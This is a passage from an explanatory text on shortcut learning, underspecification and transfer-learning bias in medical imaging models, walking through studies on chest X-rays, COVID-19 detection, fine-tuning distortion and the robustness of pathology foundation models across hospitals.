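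A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people use the model. The asthma rule was a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues called the problem "shortcut learning" in 2020. Other researchers write of spurious correlations, or of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

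Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
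| Indiana University | 3,807 | 3,683 | 39 (1.0%) |

The rate at Mount Sinai is so high partly because most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. All of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labels also differ. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from the radiologists' reports counted an X-ray as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

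The researchers trained a neural network with nearly seven million parameters on the NIH X-rays, another on those from Mount Sinai, and a third on both. They never split an NIH or Mount Sinai patient's X-rays between training and test data, which rules out one of the leaks Kapoor and Narayanan describe. They used the Indiana X-rays only for external validation. The table gives each model's AUC on each test set.

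| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Yet when it was tested on each of the two hospitals separately, it scored only 0.733 and 0.805, about the same as the single-hospital models. The model therefore looks excellent only when the test mixes patients from both hospitals.

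To see how mixing can raise the AUC, imagine a "model" that never looks at the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. When the AUC compares a random positive case with a random negative one, a tie counts as half a win. Let *a* be the share of positive cases that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of negative cases that come from NIH. The positive case wins if it comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, which has probability *ab*. The two tie if they come from the same hospital. So

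$$\mathrm{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

From the site counts, *a* is 14,515 out of 15,868, or 0.915, and *b* is 110,767 out of 138,648, or 0.799, so the AUC on all the data is about 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for the same exercise on their test set. Knowing only the hospital therefore gives a higher AUC on the pooled test than the networks achieved within a single hospital.

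The same shares explain how the third model reached 0.931. In about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares, the positive case comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. Given its modest scores within each hospital, the model must have ranked roughly 98% or more of these mixed pairs correctly to reach 0.931. A doctor at Mount Sinai never has to compare patients across the two hospitals, so the relevant figure for her is 0.805.

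Most of the drop to 0.815 also comes from the pooled score being too high. The model did no worse in Indiana than it had within the hospitals that supplied its training data, and it did better there than either single-hospital model. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, though, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

The calculation matters because a network can tell where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough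 to identify it with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images explain this.

A hospital does not avoid this problem by training a model only on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after they looked through the images themselves.

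This shows only that the networks could have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the table below, the column for ranking by hospital gives the result of applying the formula above to the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

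| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from ranking by hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network scored about the same on the internal test as in Indiana. As the rates moved further apart, its internal score rose, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana scores fell somewhat, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the data don't establish that the shortcut made the network worse there. The internal gains came from using the hospital as a cue, because the researchers designed the experiment to change only the difference in rates.

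### COVID-19 and the limits of external validation

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The 408 positive images came from an online collection that volunteers and researchers had assembled from publications and other web sources, and the negatives were the 112,120 NIH images. The networks did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They had expected the Spanish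 data to be cleaner, because its positive and negative images came from the same region and were published by the same research team. However, networks trained on the Spanish images showed the same pattern when tested on the first dataset.

The researchers tested two other possible reasons for the drop, and neither appeared to explain it. One was that complex networks might be unusually prone to learning accidents of the data, but simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from an existing network, had the same gap. The other was that "positive" might have meant different things in the two datasets. Images from publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test and perhaps normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs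 of the disease.

They then edited images to test particular cues, including some that heat maps had suggested. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's positioning. These edits are stronger evidence than the drop in performance because they change one feature without changing the patient's lungs.

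External validation can miss shortcuts that also work in the new data. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep part of its score in Spain without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared at the new hospitals and part of the rest came from shortcuts that also worked there. The size of that part is uncertain. For example, the researchers showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, but not how much the COVID-19 networks relied on it.

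Zech and colleagues describe how a network could learn to identify collapsed lungs by detecting the chest tubes doctors insert to treat them. In the NIH data, many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a tube. A network that detects tubes would pass validation at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way. In an emergency department, it would miss patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones doctors need to find.

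### When the test cannot choose between models

In the pooled X-ray data, using the wrong cue improved the test score. A model can also end up with a wrong cue when the right one would have scored just as well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. (The set of near-best models is known as the Rashomon set, a term that does not by itself say anything about new settings.)

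A toy case with two features shows the problem. Suppose the outcome *y* always equals $x_1$, and in the training data $x_2$ happens to equal $x_1$ as well. Consider the models

$$\hat y = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

Every one of them is perfect on the training data, whatever the value of *w*, and every one is perfect on a held-out test from the same source. Now suppose that in use $x_2$ becomes independent of $x_1$, with both having mean 0 and variance 1. The error on a case is $x_1 - \hat y = (1-w)(x_1 - x_2)$, and since the difference of two independent variables with variance 1 has variance 2, the average squared error is

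$$2(1-w)^2$$

The model with $w=1$ still has an error of 0. The error is 0.5 with $w=0.5$ and 2 with $w=0$, which is twice the error of always predicting 0. No amount of further data from the original source would distinguish these models.

What then determines *w*? Suppose training starts from weights $a_0$ on $x_1$ and $b_0$ on $x_2$ and adjusts both by gradient descent, the step-by-step method described above. Because the two features are identical in the training data, each step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights never changes, and training stops when they add up to 1. This gives

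$$w = \frac{1 + a_0 - b_0}{2}$$

Starting weights of 0.4 and −0.4 give $w=0.9$ and an error of 0.02 in use, while starting weights of −0.4 and 0.4 give $w=0.1$ and an error of 1.62. Developers usually draw the starting weights at random, so in this example chance determines whether the model is good or useless, and developers would be unlikely to report which weights they drew.

D'Amour and colleagues give a more realistic example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. Researchers can estimate this rate from early data, but not $\beta$ and *D* separately. If infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 per day, people might be infectious for 5 days with $\beta = 0.3$, or for 20 days with $\beta = 0.15$. The two curves are almost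 the same for the first weeks, but in the model about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. Epidemiologists therefore use outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether real systems behave like the toy example by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting models scored about the same on the ordinary test, then compared them on a stress test, which uses data designed to probe a particular weakness.

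Fifty networks trained on ImageNet photographs had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the original photographs was almost no help in predicting which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

In medical imaging, the researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, and results on smaller test sets vary more by chance, but the difference was larger than the smaller sample would usually produce (one-sided *p* = 0.007).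 Two of the networks gave similarly accurate probabilities for all four familiar types of camera, but the accuracy of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth.

The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten networks that classify skin conditions differed more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for this in one skin type (798 images, *p* = 0.03) but a plausible one in another (437 images, *p* = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and because they looked at several skin types, a single *p*-value of 0.03 is weak evidence.

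One study used the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test. Most patients have this test in the morning as part of a routine panel, but sicker patients have extra tests at other hours. A model can therefore learn something about risk from when staff order a test, whatever the result. That cue depends on the hospital's routines, which may change.

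The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three types of network unit. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many cases a model finds with how often its alarms are right. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. Part of this spread may come from the type of unit, but even between two versions that differed only in the seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. The changes also pushed some predictions across the alarm threshold in both versions, mostly for different patients and times.

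Underspecification also affects linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict pressure in the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so regularly that a researcher can choose any one of them to represent the group. The choice hardly affected accuracy for British people, whose data the models were trained on, but it affected accuracy considerably for people of other backgrounds. The correlation between the models' rankings in the two populations was only 0.135. Although anyone could read the models' weights, a reader could not choose well among them without knowing which variants affect the eye and which merely accompany those that do.

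### Two failures that need different remedies

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which the model with the best test score is itself wrong for deployment. This happens in the toy case if $x_2$ still equals the outcome in the training data but $x_1$ is the outcome plus random noise with variance 0.25. The best model that uses only $x_1$ has an average squared error of 0.2 on the held-out test, while the model that uses only $x_2$ has an error of 0. If $x_2$ becomes unrelated to the outcome after deployment, the $x_2$ model's error rises to 2, while the $x_1$ model's error stays at 0.2.

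Dermatologists mark the skin around suspicious spots with surgical ink, and in 2019 Winkler and colleagues reported that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink. The ink may reflect things the dermatologist knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for such photographs has to use it. But a network meant to help with the diagnosis will be used before anyone has drawn on the patient's skin. The hospital cue in the pooled X-ray data is similar, since it also carries real information about who in that pool has pneumonia.

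If the failure is structural, retraining with another seed will tend to produce the same defect, so a developer who compares several versions may be reassured to find that they behave alike. Removing the shortcut also lowers the test score, so a team that chooses models by that score will put it back. If the failure comes from underspecification, the versions will perform differently on the right stress test, and correcting the problem need not reduce accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found that a kidney model trained without any record of the time scored just as well on the ordinary test, though they call this result preliminary.

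Both problems can occur at once. In one experiment, 100 language models had to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to. All of them were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate on the ordinary test. On sentences designed to expose a shortcut, the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. The stereotype was present in every model's training text, and the random seed influenced how strongly each model came to use it.

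Retraining with new seeds often produces models too similar to reveal the problem. Teney and colleagues therefore train several models together and penalise them for responding to the same features. For each model they compute the input gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients of every pair of models, so it is zero when the gradients are at right angles. In the toy case the gradient is $(w, 1-w)$, so the models with $w=1$ and $w=0$ have gradients exactly at right angles. A second penalty keeps the models from differing only in how they treat meaningless patterns of pixels.

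If several such models still predict well, the task is underspecified, meaning that the data are compatible with more than one solution. Someone then has to choose among the models, for example by using a validation set from the new setting or an expert's knowledge of which features matter.

### Correcting a shortcut

The simplest remedy is to change the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Zech and colleagues did this in the set with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, where the internal and external scores agreed. This remedy works only for cues that someone has identified and recorded. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the model will be used on, and training the model to predict something more closely tied to the disease, such as the severity of the visible signs.

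When developers can't collect new data, they can try to repair the model. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing so under conditions meant to resemble medical research, where data are scarce and shortcuts are strong. Eight of their nine datasets had 1,000 images each for training and validation combined, and in the hardest versions the shortcut matched the correct answer in 98% of cases. The shortcut was wrong for the other two groups of images, each of which had eight images for training and two for validation.

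One of these datasets contains images of tissue samples from two hospitals, and the images from each hospital have a different colour cast. Almost all the healthy samples came from one hospital and almost all the cancerous ones from the other. The uncorrected network classified 99% of the validation images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.3%, little better than guessing, on a test with equal numbers of images from all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

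Most of the repairs need group labels, which record for each image both the correct answer and whether the shortcut is present. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the influence. A method called Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; L_g(f)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group *g*. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of the network, on a set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the right features and that the last layer gives them too little weight. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes the component along that direction from the values for every image. RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network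 with a penalty for responding to it.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation doesn't need group labels. A program alters each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the colour of the tissue is different, the teacher judges that the correct answer is the same, and the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones. The last column shows the mean of the nine results that Delzer and Bender report for each method when the group labels are correct.

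| Method | What it requires | Tissue images, two rare groups | Tissue images, one rare group | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 55.3% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels, enough images of every group | 63.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images | 72.6% | 81.0% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Labels for the shortcut, a clean internal direction for it | 72.1% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
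| RR-ClArC | Labels for the shortcut, a clean internal direction for it | 81.3% | 75.1% | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A teacher free of the bias, realistic altered images | 78.7% | 75.4% | 84.1% |

Nearly all the methods helped on most datasets, and counterfactual knowledge distillation performed best overall. The ranking calls for caution, partly because Bender helped develop the winning method. That method also had better information than the other methods, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage, because its inventors recommend retraining on images the network has not seen and there were none to spare. On the tissue images with one rare group, the two methods with the best averages did not help. Delzer and Bender also note that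 earlier independent comparisons, which did not include the newest methods, sometimes found ordinary training as good as the corrections.

The assumptions are harder to meet than they appear in the table. Few medical datasets come with group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them automatically by clustering heat maps of the network's decisions, but they could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. For some of the others, they succeeded only after a long search, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut would have found it. Most of the corrections worked less well with the automatic labels.

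Choosing a method's settings is also difficult when the rare groups are this small. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky prediction may decide which version of the model a developer keeps.

If the shortcut and the answer agree in every training case, as in the first COVID-19 dataset, the rare groups are empty, and group DRO and deep feature reweighting lack the examples they need. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods, which makes a network insensitive to where an image came from, fails for the same reason. When the source and the diagnosis coincide, removing information about the source also removes information about the diagnosis. Counterfactual knowledge distillation can still work in principle, because the teacher supplies the missing information. But the teacher would have to recognise the altered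 feature as irrelevant, which is easy for a watermark and much harder for a faint difference in image processing that radiologists have never had a reason to notice.

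## What a model carries over when it is adapted to a new task

A hospital that wants a network to recognise a rare disease may have only a few hundred labelled images, too few to train a large network from scratch. Developers usually start instead from a model that someone else trained on other data. This approach needs fewer labelled images and often raises accuracy, but the finished model depends partly on data its developers have never seen.

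### Pretraining and adaptation

In pretraining, the first of transfer learning's two stages, developers train a network on a large dataset, such as the ImageNet photographs or a collection of tissue images. The network's layers turn each image into a representation, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. A foundation model is a network pretrained on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks.

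In the second stage, a developer attaches a new final layer, called the head, and trains it on labelled cases from the new task. For an input *x*, the adapted model computes

$$f(x) = v \cdot g_B(x)$$

where $g_B$ is the pretrained part, with parameters *B*, and *v* is the set of weights in the head. The developer can freeze *B* and train only *v*, which researchers call linear probing. For a yes-or-no task this amounts to logistic regression on the representation. The alternative is full fine-tuning, which changes *B* and *v* together.

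Adapting a model changes its parameters, and often the task it performs. When researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, they were not adapting it, because they applied it to new patients with every parameter unchanged. A model can also be adapted and then moved, for example when a company adapts a foundation model on one hospital's images and sells the result to other hospitals. If the model then fails, the fault may lie in the pretraining, the adaptation or the move.

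### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that, on data unlike the new training set, fine-tuning a whole model can do worse than adjusting only part of it, even though full fine-tuning can change everything.

Suppose the correct output is always $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained part of the model computes a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The head multiplies this feature by one number, $v$, so the model is correct on every input if $v = 1$. If $x_2$ is 0 throughout the new training data, linear probing gives $v = 1$, and the model stays correct when $x_2$ later varies.

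Fine-tuning might start from $v = 0$. It changes *v* and $b_1$ together until $vb_1 = 1$, but it never changes $b_2$, because the slope of the loss for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$. If the steps are small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1 throughout. Solving the two equations gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$, and the finished model computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$$

This model is perfect on the training data and on any held-out test from the same source, but it understates the effect of $x_2$ by 21%. Starting from $v = 2$ would give a coefficient of 1.82 instead. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training has changed the pretrained features in the directions the new data cover but not in the others, so the changed and unchanged parts no longer match.

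The general proof covers linear networks with two layers. It assumes that the pretrained features are nearly perfect and that later cases vary in directions missing from the training data. The evidence for deep networks comes from experiments that adapted pretrained image networks and tested them on ten shifted datasets. In one case, the training images were sketches and the shifted images were photographs, paintings and clip art.

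| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

About a third of the gap between the first two methods on shifted data comes from the sketches. Fine-tuning also did worse on familiar data there, perhaps because the training set was fairly small. Without the sketches, the gap is still 5 points. Fine-tuning did better on the two shifted datasets whose makers designed them to closely imitate the original. It could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer, which fits the theory because fine-tuning then has less to damage.

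The third method trains the head first and then the whole network. In the small example, the head already has $v = 1$ when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left and nothing changes. In the deep networks, the features still changed, but far less. The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is so small that distortion probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

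*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking among frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned models. Results varied with the task, the amount of data and the method of evaluation. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) had confirmed external validation, without which a loss like the one Kumar and colleagues found would not show up. Just 10 studies reported anything about whether the model's stated probabilities were accurate or how uncertain its predictions were.

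### Biases that survive adaptation

Fine-tuning did not change $b_2$ because the new data contained nothing that would change it. In that example $b_2$ was correct, but Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a wrong weight can persist for the same reason. If a pretrained model responds to a cue that never appears in the new training data, nothing in that data trains the model to stop responding to it.

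To test this, they pasted a small yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, used the altered dataset to pretrain networks, and adapted those networks to other tasks whose images had no squares. They then added the square to test images that the adapted networks had classified correctly. This changed the predictions more often than it did for networks pretrained on clean photographs. The effect appeared across many tasks when they trained only the head. It was weaker after full fine-tuning, and weaker still in most of the other network designs they tried.

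Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding yellow squares at random to the new training data, so that the square was unrelated to the label. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning but only reduced it with a frozen network, because the head can reweight the features in the representation but cannot change them.

After an experiment with artificial yellow squares, researchers tested a more realistic bias using faces. They pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on a set in which 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men and 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women. They then adapted it using only women, half of them old. The adapted network was still more likely to classify a man as old. When they trained only the head, the network's final layer, adding men to the new data, balanced by age, did not remove the bias.

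In their most realistic test, the researchers adapted ordinary ImageNet networks, with nothing planted in them, to CIFAR-10. This is a set of small photographs in ten categories, none of which is a fence. Overlaying a chain-link pattern on the test images pushed the adapted networks' predictions towards particular categories, but did not affect networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that adapted models can inherit biases, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with almost no loss of accuracy. This fits the result with the yellow squares, where balanced data also worked once all the layers could change. Adaptation can also reduce a bias slightly. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much image classifiers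 depend on where something appears in the picture, and found slightly less dependence in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch.

All these corrections require the developer to know the cue. Similarly, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that methods that protect labelled groups, such as Group DRO, have no direct control over a group nobody has labelled. They prove that such a method can do no better than ordinary training for an omitted group, or even do worse, but they don't prove that it harms every omitted group.

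### Encoding a hospital and relying on it

Pasting a yellow square onto an image tests whether the model uses the square. Much of the research on medical foundation models instead measures whether the representation contains information about which hospital the data came from.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models for *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They used 2,000 small tissue images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For the model Phikon-v2, a logistic regression on the representation identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. They also defined a robustness index. For every image, they took the 50 images with the most similar representations and calculated

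$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

with both counts summed over all images. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. In this dataset a representation with no information at all would also score about 1, because two random images are as likely to share a centre as a cancer type. The index therefore shows which signal is stronger, but not how strong either one is.

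A representation encodes the hospital if some classifier can recover the hospital from it. A model relies on the hospital if its predictions would change when only the hospital's signature changed. Suppose a new scanner adds the same list of numbers, *s*, to the representation of every image. The model's score for a patient then changes by

$$v \cdot (g_B(x) + s) - v \cdot g_B(x) = v \cdot s$$

If *s* is large, one can tell which scanner took the image. But if *v* is at right angles to *s*, the score stays the same, so the model encodes which scanner was used without relying on that information.

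De Jong and colleagues have some evidence of reliance. They classified each image by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours and, when the answer was wrong, checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, a fifth would come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did, which shows that the centre contributed to that classifier's errors. Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, a trained head can learn to disregard *s*, so its errors might be quite different.

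What a model encodes is also weak evidence of what it learned in pretraining. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Rahbar (2026) examined brain scans from six sites. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a simple classifier scored 0.95 at identifying the site from the deepest layer of a pretrained brain model. It did as well with an untrained copy with random weights (0.96), and with no model at all, using scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points. The scans already contained the site information, and the networks preserved it. Rahbar recommends repeating any test of what a model encodes on an untrained copy and on the raw input.

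The most direct way to test whether a model relies on the hospital signal it encodes is to scan the same people, or the same tissue slides, on several machines and compare the predictions. Few datasets allow this, and Rahbar's did not. Researchers can imitate it by editing images, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. They can also delete the hospital's signal from the model's representation and measure how accuracy changes at hospitals that were not in the training data.

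Rahbar tried the last of these on a model that outlines brain structures. Before the deletion, the model's outlines at unseen sites overlapped with the reference outlines at 0.84, where 1 is perfect, so it worked at new sites despite its strong site signal. The overlap fell to 0.18 after he deleted the directions that carried the site from all five stages of the network, but only to 0.83 when he deleted the same number of random directions. The directions that distinguish the sites evidently also carry information about anatomy, so a drop in accuracy after deletion doesn't prove that the model was using the site as a shortcut. The reference outlines came from a program designed to tolerate differences between scanners, which may have inflated the score of 0.84.

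A less drastic deletion subtracts each hospital's average representation from the representations of all its images, which removes a constant shift such as *s*. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tried this on 5,036 slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals, holding out each hospital in turn. They report in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* that the average AUC for detecting cancer rose from 0.820 to 0.827, a change that chance could explain (*P* = 0.10).

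An AUC calculated within one hospital is poorly suited to detecting reliance on that hospital, so it is weak evidence that the model hardly relied on it. In the linear case, $v \cdot s$ is the same for every patient there, so it does not change their ranking. It would still move patients across a fixed threshold for raising an alarm. The researchers' network is not linear, so the argument holds only roughly for it.

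Subtracting each hospital's average can also do harm. Suppose a feature averages 1 on cancerous slides and 0 on healthy ones. If half of a hospital's slides are cancerous, the feature's average there is 0.5, and a typical cancerous slide has a value of 0.5 after the subtraction. At a hospital where a tenth are cancerous, the same slide would have a value of 0.9. In the Korean data, the share of cancerous slides ranged from 29% to 49%.

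### Tests across laboratories

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) measured this harm in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They froze 15 pretrained networks and trained a head on each to recognise five types of white blood cell in one public dataset. They then tested the models on three other datasets made with different equipment, including one of smartphone images. For each cell type, they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of those cells that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that type that are correct. They reported the average across cell types, called macro-F1, for which a perfect score is 1.

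All 15 models scored at least 0.98 on held-out images from the first dataset, but their scores were 34% to 72% lower on the other datasets. DinoBloom-L, a network pretrained on blood cells, scored highest on the first dataset but came tenth, with a score of 0.55, on the dataset the researchers considered most different. There it identified fewer than about a fifth of the lymphocytes and misclassified many as neutrophils, the most common white blood cell. DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on general images, identified 82% of the lymphocytes. Fine-tuning can't explain these results, because the networks were frozen.

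The models also assigned high confidence to wrong predictions. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on the home data and 35 points elsewhere. Developers often correct confidence with a single scaling factor. A factor fitted on the home data reduced the 35-point gap only to 32 points, while one fitted on labelled images from the new laboratory reduced it to 7.

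Sharma and Tapadiva then standardised the representations using the new laboratory's averages and spreads. This helped when the test contained equal numbers of each cell type, but lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 with a realistic mix, dominated by neutrophils. They got better results by averaging each predicted cell type separately and giving the types equal weight. This raised the mean score in all 18 combinations of dataset and mix they tried, by 0.059 on average, although some individual networks still got worse.

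Pathology models also vary in robustness. A study of 20 foundation models by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found that none was fully robust to differences between medical centres, although models with more training data tended to do better. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models were more robust than an older type of network, but the largest were no better than mid-sized ones. Hospitals may be able to compare models in advance, since *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by robustness and got nearly the same order on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90.

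Developers can also fine-tune a model to make it robust. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Waiv, did this to ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Every model improved, and the mean score on the PathoROB benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.87. PathoROB's robustness index uses a different scale from de Jong's, so the figures are not comparable. Before fine-tuning, when a program sorted Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node images into clusters, the clusters matched the medical centre and were unrelated to whether the tissue was cancerous. After fine-tuning, they matched whether the tissue was cancerous and were unrelated to the centre, even though none of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

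This complicates the lesson from Kumar and colleagues, whose networks were fine-tuned for a single task on a single source of data. Depending on the data and the objective, fine-tuning can evidently remove a hospital's signature as well as damage good features. However, the company is testing its own product, and its headline 43% performance gain is an average improvement in the models' summed ranks. The scores themselves changed less. On one set of 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

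### What a developer can know about the pretraining data

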